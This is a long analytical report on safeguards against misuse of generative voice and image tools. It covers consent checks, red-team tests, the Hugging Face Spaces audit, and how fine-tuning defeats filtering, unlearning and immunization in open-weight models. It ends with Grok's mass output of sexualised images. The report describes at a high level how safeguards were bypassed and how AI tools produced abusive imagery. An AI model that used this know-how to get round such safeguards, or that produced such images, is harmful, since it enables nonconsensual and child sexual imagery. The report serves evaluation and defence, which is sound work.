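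Microsoft requires a recording in which the speaker gives their own name and the name of the company that will use the synthetic voice. OpenAI's sentence mentions only OpenAI, so the recording does not show which customer the speaker agreed to work with. PatientDesk's random sentence is better evidence that the speaker is present and taking part. xAI advertises that customers in the United States, except in Illinois, can upload a sample and start using the voice immediately, which is much easier than applying through a sales team.

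None of these recordings limits what the voice can be used to say later. An actor who agrees to narrate a training course has not agreed to promote a fraudulent investment, but the same synthetic voice can be used for both. Consent checks therefore work best alongside content checks.

Synthesia sells videos in which an avatar, a lifelike on-screen presenter, speaks a script written by the customer. In a submission to the British regulator Ofcom, the company wrote that it screened all content before releasing it to clients and did not recreate anyone without their explicit recorded consent. Screening before release is stricter than the practice of most social media platforms, which usually act on a video after people have started watching it.

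Synthesia also let outsiders try to defeat its consent check, in an exercise with the US standards agency NIST and Humane Intelligence, an organisation that runs tests of AI systems. Synthesia says the testers first made avatars of themselves, to confirm that the system accepted legitimate requests, and then used several accounts to try to make avatars of other people. They made just over 40 attempts in total, and Synthesia reports that its systems withstood the test.

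The design is good because it checks honest requests as well as dishonest ones, so a system that refused everybody would not get a perfect score. But the number of attempts is small. Even if 40 attempts to copy someone else had all failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 7%. At that rate, a service with many customers could let through a fair number of fakes.

Consent checks also become harder to apply when a product generates a face instead of copying one. Synthesia now lets customers create avatars with an image model, so there may be no filmed person whose consent the company can record. Synthesia acknowledges that this moves some of its safeguards, and it still prohibits avatars of celebrities, public figures and people who have died. A company can check for famous faces, but it has no list of everyone's classmates and colleagues, so this check protects private people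 less well than recorded consent does.

Respeecher, a voice-cloning company that often works for the film industry, seeks consent for the voices it clones for business clients and offers everyone else a marketplace of ready-made voices. Marketplace users cannot define their own voices, according to Bulakh (2024). The company also attaches Content Credentials, a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin, to marketplace audio. Bulakh expects that listeners will naturally become suspicious of audio without such a record, but that seems optimistic while most genuine recordings don't have one either.

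Developers who run open models can add a consent check too. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a "voice consent gate" for cloning tools and supplies an example with reusable code. This makes it easier for careful developers to add a check, but doesn't stop others from leaving it out.

### What companies report and what they leave out

The largest collection of such accounts comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, news organisations and civil-society groups. In February 2023 it launched a voluntary framework for responsible synthetic media. Its *From Principles to Practices* (2024) analyses 11 case studies of how organisations including OpenAI, Adobe, Synthesia, Respeecher, TikTok and the BBC applied the framework.

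Companies that make generation tools should moderate content themselves and not leave the job to the platforms where people post it. Synthesia, for example, sorts videos into obviously harmful, obviously harmless and a grey zone, which has included misleading videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency. If it refuses to make such a video, social media platforms have one fewer to find. A platform's own moderation then gives a second chance to catch what Synthesia missed.

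Customers sometimes care about a supplier's safeguards. CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, considered using AI to hide a source's identity but decided against it, partly because the software's provider had taken too little responsibility for how people used the tool.

The collection contains much less about how often safeguards fail. Only three of the 11 cases (Synthesia, Respeecher and the dating company Bumble) focus on distinguishing malicious uses from creative ones, while OpenAI's and Adobe's are mainly about labelling images and recording where they came from. According to Partnership on AI's *How Respeecher enables creative uses of its voice-cloning technology while preventing misuse*, the company's greatest obstacle was telling an audience that a voice is synthetic without spoiling the film. That problem has little to do with how many impostors try to use its software.

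The organisations in the collection had also chosen to support the framework and to describe their practices in public. A company that knew its safeguards were poor would have little reason to volunteer. Partnership on AI itself warns that voluntary commitments won't ensure that companies document their difficult decisions. Its later analysis, *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, describes the 18 organisations it covers as a "limited sample".

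These reports are good evidence of how a company designed its product, and some also give a detection rate on a test that the company built, as OpenAI's did in 2024. But the reports are poor evidence of how much misuse the product prevents, because a company can count the abuse it catches but not the abuse it misses. A service that blocks 1,000 abusive requests in a month has blocked a share (b) of about 91% if people made 1,100 such requests and 10% if they made 10,000, but the company counts 1,000 in both cases.

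The usual ways of improving a filter do not fully solve the problem of missed fakes. Synthesia's *Why we're partnering with Cinder* says the company has refined its classifiers using enforcement decisions, appeals, customer feedback and tests by people trying to break them. Appeals help find wrongly blocked videos, since honest customers have a reason to complain. The customer who made a missed fake will not complain about it, and its victim may never learn which product was used.

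Companies also cannot see what people do after a refusal. Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* describes its consent requirement as an effective barrier to misuse "for our platform". That qualifier is accurate, because Synthesia cannot tell from its records whether the people it turns away use another tool, and so cannot measure displacement.

### Tests of voice-cloning products

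Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by trying to misuse a product themselves. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests consumer goods, did this with voice cloning and published the results in March 2025. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes the method. The researchers chose six companies with free or cheap products and different safeguards, and tried to clone a colleague's voice with each product using only publicly available audio.

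The researchers succeeded easily with four of the six companies: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four only asked them to tick a box or make a similar statement confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. As with PatientDesk's instant clone, nobody checked whether this was true. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, required the customer to speak a particular phrase before they would create a clone, but IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) notes that these checks were not foolproof.

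Four of the companies, including Descript, required only a name, an email address or both to open an account. Consumer Reports recommended that companies also collect credit card details so they could trace a fraudulent recording to a customer. It also proposed that they have the speaker read a unique script, block clones of influential people, and refuse text that contains phrases common in scams. Refusing such text would cover a gap in the consent checks, which don't examine what the cloned voice says.

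The result shows that a fraudster who looked at a few well-known voice-cloning products in early 2025 would soon have found one without real checks. It does not show that two thirds of all such products lacked them, because Consumer Reports chose the companies to represent a range of practices. As the piracy studies suggest, one strict company has a limited effect if its customers can easily switch to a lax competitor. Some of the companies may have tightened their rules since the test.

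People have misused products of this kind. Brookman cites the 2024 case in which a political consultant and a magician used ElevenLabs to clone Joe Biden's voice for an automated call discouraging people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Brookman also argues that the culprits in the vast majority of the frauds and fakes the testimony describes used commercial tools rather than building their own. If this is true of voice fraud in general, stricter hosted products could hinder a large share of it. But the testimony draws on news reports and consumers' own accounts, and a family that receives a call in a grandson's voice rarely finds out what software the caller used.

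A 2026 complaint about Speechify by the Consumer Federation of America cites more than $7.7 billion in losses that older Americans reported in 2025, an average of over $38,000 per victim. That total covers many kinds of scams, and the complaint's figures don't separate out those that used cloned voices, so they don't show how much was lost to voice cloning.

Stricter rules at all six companies would still leave open-source cloning software available. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged this in an interview with Claburn. She claims only that companies have techniques that make cloning without consent "a bit harder", in a comment quoted in Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. That added difficulty is more likely to deter a prankster than a gang that earns thousands of dollars from each successful call.

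### The audit of Hugging Face

Voice-cloning companies usually choose the model they offer and decide how customers can use it. On Hugging Face, by contrast, people can turn a model into a free hosted tool that works in a web browser. The company calls these tools Spaces and had about 1.5 million of them by July 2026.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) ran three separate studies of how easily people could use Spaces to make NCII, and reported them in *Unmoderated by Design*, written for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Later accounts have sometimes blended the three studies.

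In the first, they looked for safeguards in the tools' code. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative task, up to 100 from each. They then had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the user's text or uploaded picture. Those that checked the output typically used Stable Diffusion's own filter for sexual images.

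A code review can miss safeguards, because the model a Space uses may itself refuse harmful requests. The language model may also have misread some of the code. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore directly tested the models behind the top image-editing Spaces, as ranked by Hugging Face's default measure of relevance. They gave each model a picture of a woman, AI-generated to avoid harming anyone, and asked it in plain words to undress her. Seven of the nine models complied.

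These nine models were ranked by relevance, not by number of users, although news coverage such as *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) has described them as the most popular tools on the platform. Nine models are also too few to give a reliable rate for all the others. Still, the test shows that a person who opened the image-editing category and started at the top would probably have found a working tool within a minute or two. Stan adds that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, though researchers have defeated the filters on leading hosted generators.

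In the third study, Bouchaud and Semenzin examined what people wanted from such tools. They set up their own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them as sexual, and recorded what users asked for over one week. The Spaces never generated anything and returned an error message to everyone. Removing duplicates left 1,081 requests in 33 languages. The researchers sorted these with an AI model and checked some of the results by hand.

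They classed 73% of the requests as sexual. Of these, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. That is roughly 650 requests, or three in five of the total. Almost all the people in those pictures were women. Of the sexual requests, 6.7%, or about 50, targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound, because they didn't present their Spaces as sexual tools. But it could be too high for image-editing Spaces in general. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not record accounts or internet addresses, so they could not tell 50 people from one person who made 50 different requests. The error message may have raised the figure further, because someone who wanted to remove a background could quickly go back to another app, whereas someone whom other products had already refused had more reason to reword the request and try again.

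Restrictions elsewhere may partly explain the mix of users. People with ordinary edits to make can use Gemini or ChatGPT, so abusive requests make up a larger share of those sent to products with no filter. The 73% may therefore include some displacement from stricter products. But users in the study were not asked which products they had tried before, and some may have started with Hugging Face because it was free.

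A filter that blocked every celebrity would have let nearly all of these requests through, because recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of them. Most of the others seemed to concern ordinary people, although Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the pictures showed someone real.

The audit also shows that hosting alone gives little protection if nobody uses the controls it allows. Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without consent, but the people who built the Spaces had mostly added no checks, and Bouchaud and Semenzin found nothing from the platform that made up for this. They add that people who make such images now usually rely on cloud services instead of running models on their own machines. If so, enforcement by hosts could affect a large part of the problem, even though the models remain public.

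Enforcement looks technically possible. In August 2026, AI Forensics updated its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to describe a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can make NCII. The group ran it on Spaces and found ones that could. A platform with 1.5 million tools could not inspect them all by hand, but it could run such a test before listing an image editor and again after each change. The audit has also brought political pressure. Two days after it appeared, the US Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to Hugging Face that cited the audit's findings.

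### A developer's own app and the apps built on its API

The refusals Stan describes came from Google's and OpenAI's own apps. Other companies can build apps on the same developers' APIs, and a safety report on a developer's own app may not apply to those apps.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tried to misuse it. They used an internal tool in the first three phases and the real iPhone app in the fourth. OpenAI wrote in its report that its account of the risks focused on ChatGPT and that outside testing of the API was still under way. Anyone who used the report to judge another company's app built on the model had to assume that the results applied there too.

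The difference is larger for GPT-Live. When ChatGPT's voice model needs help with a difficult request, it passes the work to another OpenAI model, and the answer benefits from that model's safety training. OpenAI tested the voice model in this arrangement for its July 2026 report. In September, the company opened the voice model to outside developers. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers can choose which model receives the work, including one from another company, so the voice model might read out an answer from a model that OpenAI never tested.

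Some safeguards still apply in every app. OpenAI adds its watermark to supported GPT-Live audio from both ChatGPT and the API, and requires a consent recording from anyone whose voice an eligible customer wants to copy. These measures run on OpenAI's servers, so the app maker cannot simply leave them out. The app maker does decide other things, such as who can open an account and how to respond to a victim's complaint.

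Abusive users are also harder for the model's provider to identify when they use someone else's app. OpenAI allows each organisation 100 voices made from descriptions, including any that the organisation's app creates for its customers. If 20 of an app's 50,000 users are trying to deceive people, OpenAI receives their requests mixed with everyone else's unless the app passes on something that distinguishes them. OpenAI can cut off the whole app, but only the app maker may be able to identify those 20 users.

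Privacy arrangements can widen this gap. Some organisations use OpenAI's API with Zero Data Retention, a setting that limits what OpenAI stores. Under this setting, they can generate GPT-Live speech but cannot create voices. OpenAI could still check the speech while the model is producing it, but would have no stored recording to examine if a victim came forward a month later. A hospital has good reasons to want this protection for its patients' calls, but the setting leaves most of the responsibility for noticing a pattern of abuse to the customer.

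Many third-party apps reach their users through an app store, which could inspect them. To test how well this works, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tried 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores by hand. They found that 109 of them (70%) could produce NCII, according to their working paper, which beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) summarises. The apps presented themselves as harmless fun, for instance as a way to make friends laugh.

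This sample is much larger than those in the Hugging Face test and the Consumer Reports study, and a teenager could install these products on a phone. The results show what the apps can do, not how often people use them for abuse. A failure also does not show which company was at fault, because an app may run on an open model with no filter or on a hosted model whose provider has left the checks to the app maker.

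To measure the gap directly, researchers would need to send the same requests to one model through its developer's own app and through other companies' apps. The Hugging Face and face-swap tests instead compare products that may run on different models. Tests of xAI's Grok, which people could reach by several routes, come closer to a direct measurement.

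## Laboratory tests of safeguards in models that users can download

Most safeguards in hosted products run on the provider's servers, so they don't come with a model that people download. A developer who publishes a model's weights can still try to limit what the model produces by including a filter or changing the weights. Researchers test these limits by attacking them as an abuser might and recording how much work it takes to restore the blocked ability.

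### Beside the model and inside it

A filter supplied with an open model is a separate program that users can switch off, as they could with Stable Diffusion's. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) still consider such filters valuable. For example, an honest app maker can use one to block nudity.

Users cannot simply switch off a safeguard built into the model itself. The developer can leave certain images out of the training data so that the model never learns to produce them, or train a finished model to lose an ability it already has. But users of an open model can change its weights too. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can restore what the developer took out. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers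 can only hope to make the work laborious.

Developers could also hold back part of the model, as Mistral did with its voice encoder. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping some layers of a model on a server, or encrypting the model so that it works only with the developer's help. Either would give the developer back some control, but the model would no longer be fully open. Neither looks ready for wide use. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts of a model, and current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, which are tiny by today's standards.

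### Filtering the training data

Image models can combine things they have only seen separately, so removing CSAM from a model's training data does not by itself prevent the model from producing CSAM. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a 2024 case study by the child-safety non-profit Thorn, calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 a uniquely high risk partly for this reason. The model's training data contained sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children, as well as some CSAM. Thorn and others therefore advise developers to remove depictions of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

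Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing images of children from a model's training data prevents it from generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They could not legally or ethically use CSAM, so they tried to generate pictures of a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for sexual content. They used two public datasets, one of 2.3 million captioned images and one of 34 million. For each, they trained one image model from scratch on the full dataset and another on a version with images of children filtered out.

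The first problem was the filter's accuracy. The best of more than 20 detection methods caught 94% of the pictures that showed a child, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of those that didn't. On the larger dataset, the chosen filter removed more than a quarter of the images and still left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children. Commercial developers train on billions of images, so a similar filter would leave millions of pictures of children.

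Creţu and colleagues then asked people to judge the models' pictures, and calculated how many attempts an abuser would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The filtered models needed 12 attempts on the smaller dataset and nine on the larger one, and automatically refined prompts cut this to nine and seven. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23% per picture. A picture takes seconds to make on a graphics processor, so the filter would delay an abuser by perhaps a minute. However, the children in the filtered models' pictures looked seven to eight years older on average than those from the unfiltered models.

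Sixteen minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics processor removed most of what protection there was. Afterwards, the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset needed only one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the one trained on the larger dataset needed no extra attempts. The difference in apparent age shrank to about three years.

In another test, the researchers adapted the models to depict three child actors who were not in the training data. Filtering did not significantly change how well the models could then depict them. This result matters most for victims whom the abuser knows, but the evidence is weaker. Each model produced ten pictures per child, and the five raters were people the researchers knew. A test of that size could easily miss a moderate effect.

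Better detection would not solve the problem for open models. To imitate a perfect filter on training data, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared after the model's release. About 100 attempts to produce the character with prompts failed. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. The result shows that keeping a concept out of the training data does not guarantee that a model can't be made to produce it later, although a cartoon cat is probably easier to teach than many other concepts.

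Filtering also affected harmless pictures. One filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and both drew mothers who looked older. More drastic filtering can make it harder to prompt a model for the content that was removed. The developers of GLIDE, an earlier image model, removed all pictures of people from one version's training data and then could not prompt that version to draw anyone, though few customers would want an image generator with that limitation.

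Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of the training data offers limited protection for hosted models and none for open ones. Kamachee and colleagues cite the same study but still recommend filtering sexual content, because it forces an abuser to fine-tune the model first. The two groups differ mainly over whether 16 minutes of computing counts as a barrier. The experiment used pictures of faces and clothed people, so sexual content could be harder to restore, but Creţu and colleagues expect that larger training sets would make a filtered model easier to misuse.

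Filtering training data has worked better in some language models. According to Casper and colleagues, removing text about a whole scientific field can durably reduce what a model knows about it, but removing examples of simple tendencies, such as toxic language, has a less lasting effect. An image model's ability to draw nudity may be more like those simple tendencies, since people can teach a model a new visual subject with fairly few pictures.

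### Training a model to lose an ability

Retraining a model from scratch every time someone finds a problem is too expensive, so developers usually remove unwanted content from a finished model through unlearning. They adjust the weights until the model no longer produces that content, while trying to keep its other behavior unchanged.

Removing a concept thoroughly conflicts with preserving a model's ability to draw related things. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 removal methods by using them to remove everyday objects, such as horses, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and found none that did well at both. Some models no longer drew a horse when asked for one by name but still drew one when asked for a jockey at a racetrack. STEREO, one of the most thorough methods, reduced the success rate of such indirect requests to 3.5%, but it also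 cut the model's ability to draw related things, such as donkeys, by more than three quarters. SEOT, a gentler method, preserved related objects much better but let 24.5% of the indirect requests succeed.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, some of this damage is unavoidable:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here κ is the share of the unwanted concept's internal representation that overlaps with other concepts, and ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the unwanted concept. L limits how sharply the output can respond to a change in the representation, and γ is the average disturbance to everything else. If nothing overlaps, κ is zero and a clean removal is possible in principle. The more the concepts overlap, or the more thorough the removal, the greater the minimum damage. STEREO's results fit this pattern, with the least damage from removing castles, which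 had an estimated overlap of 0.27, and the most from removing dogs, which had 0.89.

The experiments didn't include nudity, but it presumably overlaps with swimwear, medical illustration and much art. If so, removing it thoroughly will make the product worse for honest users, which gives the developer a commercial reason to remove it only partially.

A user could also undo unlearning without meaning to. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that erased concepts, such as Van Gogh's painting style, can return when someone fine-tunes a model on unrelated data. The paper's remedy restricts the fine-tuning itself, so it seems to help only if the person fine-tuning the model chooses to use it.

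### Models that resist retraining

Some researchers try to make a model difficult to retrain for a particular purpose, which they call immunization. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two types of training. One preserves the model's ability to produce harmless pictures. The other increases its errors on the unwanted pictures and replaces its internal representations of them with noise, so that later retraining has less to build on.

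Researchers tested GIFT, an immunization method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They protected the model against one concept at a time, then fine-tuned it to see whether the concept returned. After ordinary unlearning, Van Gogh's style returned within 100 fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. With GIFT, it did not appear until about step 600, and even then the model mostly copied its new training pictures and couldn't apply the style to a different subject. An older immunization method, IMMA, blocked the style more completely but did much more damage to the model's harmless pictures.

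GIFT's best-known result concerns sexual content. Abdalla and colleagues checked the model after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of harmful fine-tuning, and each time it still produced noise or failed pictures. Kamachee and colleagues describe this as resistance to up to 2,500 steps, but 2,500 was the last point tested. The model might have resisted the same attack for much longer, or failed much sooner against a different one. The test was also small, using 40 sexual images split between the defence and the attack. Abdalla and colleagues say their method does not guarantee full immunity.

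Fine-tuning for 2,500 steps is not much work. Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps in 16 minutes, so 2,500 would take about eight minutes at that speed. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different training methods, but Casper and colleagues give a similar estimate for attacks on open-weight models in general. They write that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

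As with running an open model, skill is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. An abuser has to find suitable examples, get the training software to work and start again when the results are poor. But Creţu and colleagues point out that guides and one-click services have made this easier. If one person succeeds after an afternoon's work and shares the result, other abusers can use it without repeating that work.

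Immunization methods also tend to do worse when researchers other than their inventors test them. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best methods withstood only several hundred training steps in other researchers' tests. Most of that work concerned language models.

In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues reported similar weaknesses in image models in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. Immunization typically prepares a model for a simulated attack, and they tested whether it still works when the real attack is slightly different. They applied three methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with artists' styles as the forbidden content. After fine-tuning protected and unprotected models in the same way, they scored each method by how much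 less closely the protected model imitated the artist. A score of 20 means that the protected model's imitation was 20% less close than the unprotected model's, and a negative score means that it was closer.

Against the expected attack, the average scores were about 20 for IMMA, 30 for a method called CLAMP and 21 for one called MIMA. When Li and colleagues changed one ordinary training setting, the averages fell to about 3, 9 and −5. Using different training examples also weakened all three, though not always by much. For one artist, CLAMP still scored 32 after several such changes, down from 37. Preparing IMMA for the altered attack did not restore its protection.

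Li and colleagues did not test GIFT, and imitating a painter is a different task from producing sexual images, but their results still make it hard to rely on any figure that comes only from a defence's developers. The scores are also a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because they compare pictures after a fixed amount of training and don't show how much longer an attacker would need to get a good one.

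### Testing a model that its users can change

Developers usually test a model by sending it prompts and examining what it produces. This suits a hosted model, because most of its users can't do anything else. But users of an open model can also change its weights, and this kind of testing doesn't cover that. For example, no prompt could produce the Pokémon, but after fine-tuning it appeared in 87 of 100 pictures.

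*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) points out that attackers in many tests of unlearning search for cleverer prompts, so they interact with the model only through its text interface. A model can pass such a test even though much of what it supposedly forgot remains in its weights.

Creţu and colleagues propose a standard that covers both types of access. A model is secure against a given attacker if

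t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ the time to make and check one picture, and Q the number of attempts needed for a likely success. The developer chooses t_max, the time an attacker must be made to spend, which could be as long as 20 years. A test that uses only prompts sets t₁ to zero and measures Q. The provider of a hosted model can aim for a very large Q. The developer of an open model also needs a large t₁, ideally close to the time it would take to train a new model from scratch. In the experiment with glasses, t₁ was 16 minutes and the whole attack would have taken well under an hour.

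The formula also shows when fine-tuning is worth an attacker's time. The filters in that experiment were so weak that 16 minutes of fine-tuning saved only a handful of attempts, each lasting seconds, so someone who wanted a single picture would have got it faster by continuing to prompt. Fine-tuning becomes worthwhile when a safeguard is good enough to block prompts, so a prompt-only test is most misleading for the models that do best on it.

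A test under fine-tuning can measure how many examples, how much computing time and how much money an attacker needs to succeed, rather than only whether the model passes. Comparing these amounts with those for an unprotected model shows how much protection the safeguard adds. But researchers use different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this for language models by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. No list of attacks can be complete, so even a good result only shows what an attacker needs for the easiest attack that someone has tried.

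Few developers publish such tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular open video models and found no developer that had reported such tests.

### How many people would take the trouble

Laboratory tests can measure how much work it takes to defeat a safeguard, but not how many people will do that work. The researchers in these experiments already knew how to fine-tune a model, so their 16 minutes don't include the time a beginner might spend learning how, or account for the chance that the beginner gives up.

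The same barrier can therefore affect abusers very differently. Creţu and colleagues argue that people who seek CSAM should count as highly motivated, since they already break the law, use sophisticated ways to obtain material and are likely to help one another. Eight minutes of computing will hardly stop them, though it might stop an inexperienced teenager if nobody has shared a ready-made model. Even when researchers have measured the effort a barrier requires, they would need to know how many abusers there are of each type to estimate how many images it prevents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that systematic data on how common such abuse is remain limited.

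These experiments also study one model at a time, whereas an abuser can choose among many. Thorn reported in 2024 that the most popular tools for making CSAM in the dark-web communities it studied were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on adult sexual content. While such versions are available, few people have reason to spend even eight minutes on a better-protected model. Consistent with this, people made far less sexual content with the filtered Stable Diffusion 2 than with the versions before and after it, even though fine-tuning could probably have restored the ability.

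## Grok in 2025 and 2026: one model reached by several routes

Users could abuse Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, without fine-tuning anything. Its image model is closed, so every request ran on servers where xAI could have refused it. Even so, in the days around New Year 2026, Grok posted somewhere between 1.8 and 3 million sexualised pictures on X, Musk's social network. Users could reach the same model in several ways, and xAI restricted some of these before others. The case is therefore unusually close to an experiment that varies access while keeping the model fixed, although much else changed in the same weeks.

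### Replies, a tab, an app and an API

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated X Corp. and xAI under PIPEDA, the country's federal privacy law. The resulting report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), describes three routes to Grok for ordinary users. The first is @Grok, an account on X that xAI runs. A user tags it in a conversation and asks for a picture, and the account posts the result as a reply, which is public if the conversation is public. The second is the Grok tab, a chat inside X. The third is "standalone" Grok, a separate app and website that requires an xAI account. Pictures from the tab, the app and the website stay private unless the user shares a link. Developers can also pay for an API.

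xAI added image-making to these routes gradually. The tab had it from August 2024 and the standalone version from December of that year. @Grok could generate pictures from March 2025 and edit photographs about a month later. In July 2025 xAI put a new model, Grok Imagine, behind all three routes. It was better at keeping a person's face recognisable in an edited photo, which helps honest users but also makes a fake more convincing.

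xAI also chose to allow more sexual content than its competitors. Its image generator gained a "spicy mode" for adult material that summer, according to Desmarais, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. Kamachee and colleagues add that the company deliberately let API customers make sexual videos, which was fairly unusual for a leading closed model.

They also searched Reddit in November 2025 to see how often people discussed Grok Imagine. It accounted for 12.7% of the discussions they found in sexual forums, which was 0.58 times its share in ordinary forums (this works out at about 22%). The ratio was 1.39 for Wan2.x, an open-weight video model from Alibaba, and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion. Their main comparison gives even higher ratios for these two, so the exact values are uncertain, but in both comparisons the open models are more skewed towards sexual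 use than Grok Imagine. They counted discussions rather than videos, and could not tell whether any of the videos depicted real people.

These figures poorly reflect how people were using Grok a month later. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days from then, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The number of images rose fourteenfold without a new model.

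It is hard to say how much the button contributed. The button sent users to Grok's website, where they could edit a picture and then download it or post it on X. But most of the outcry concerned @Grok's replies, and users had been able to ask that account for edits since the spring. Musk's posts publicised this, and onlookers could then see from every public reply what they could ask for.

### Counting the pictures

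The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center, a non-profit that Musk had sued in 2023 over earlier research on X, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people. The same share of all 4.6 million would be about 3 million images in 11 days, or 190 a minute.

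The estimate for children is less precise. The Center used AI and then a manual check to find 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, and scaled this up to about 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for The New York Times. They ran 525,000 of Grok's posts from the first week of January through two AI models, one that detected women and one that judged whether an image was sexual, and checked some of the results by hand. They estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, or at least 41% of what it posted. This is lower than the other estimate partly because it covers only women and because their method was conservative. The order of magnitude is fairly secure, since two groups using different methods both reached totals in the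 millions.

Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, measured the hourly rate instead. Over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, Oh counted an average of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). For a later count, described in NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash*, Oh's program downloaded all of Grok's image replies for one hour each day and checked them for nudity or undress. On 7 January it found 7,751 in the hour, the highest figure reported.

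The Center's estimate implies an average of about 11,400 an hour over 11 days, and The New York Times's implies about 8,300, both higher than Oh's peak. The sources seem to differ mainly in how many images they found in total. Oh classed 85% of Grok's output as sexualised, according to Fortune (2026), which at 6,700 an hour means about 7,900 images of all kinds. Conger and colleagues' total works out at more than 20,000 an hour. Oh's program may have missed many replies, or Grok may have been less busy in the hours it covered. Either way, 7,751 is better read as a count from one hour than as the most Grok ever produced.

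None of the three counts measures NCII. The Center's definition includes people in swimwear, and the Center saw neither the users' requests nor the original photos, so it could not tell whether a picture showed a real person, whether that person had agreed, or whether the original was already sexual. Still, much of the material was plainly abusive. NBC News saw pictures in which users had got Grok to put people in transparent underwear, and The New York Times found that the women pictured included celebrities and apparently ordinary users.

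Oh also counted new undressing images on the five other leading websites for such content, which averaged 79 an hour. X's rate was about 85 times as high. This overstates the gap a little, because Oh's count for X also included pictures that were merely suggestive. More importantly, nudification tools deliver their images privately, so those images hardly appear in a count of public posts. X had overtaken the other public sources of such images, but nobody knows how it compared with the total made in private.

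A closed model inside a social network gave abusers an audience as well as a tool. In Canada, X had about 8.8 million daily users, compared with about 1.3 million for xAI's own services. A person who tagged @Grok under a woman's photo did not need to find somewhere to post the result, because the reply appeared where she and her followers would see it. Grok may well have increased total abuse, since many who joined in had probably never looked for a nudification tool. No study has surveyed them, however.

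### The restrictions of January 2026

X says it began its crisis procedure on 28 December, the day @Grok posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls. The companies searched for abusive posts and suspended some accounts, but introduced no new technical restrictions for another 11 days.

Most news coverage described two steps, a paywall on 8 or 9 January and a rule against making revealing pictures of real people on 14 January. But in the Canadian report's account, which is based on what xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, @Grok received both measures on the same day.

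| Route | Who can see the picture | Change on 8 January | Change on 14 January |
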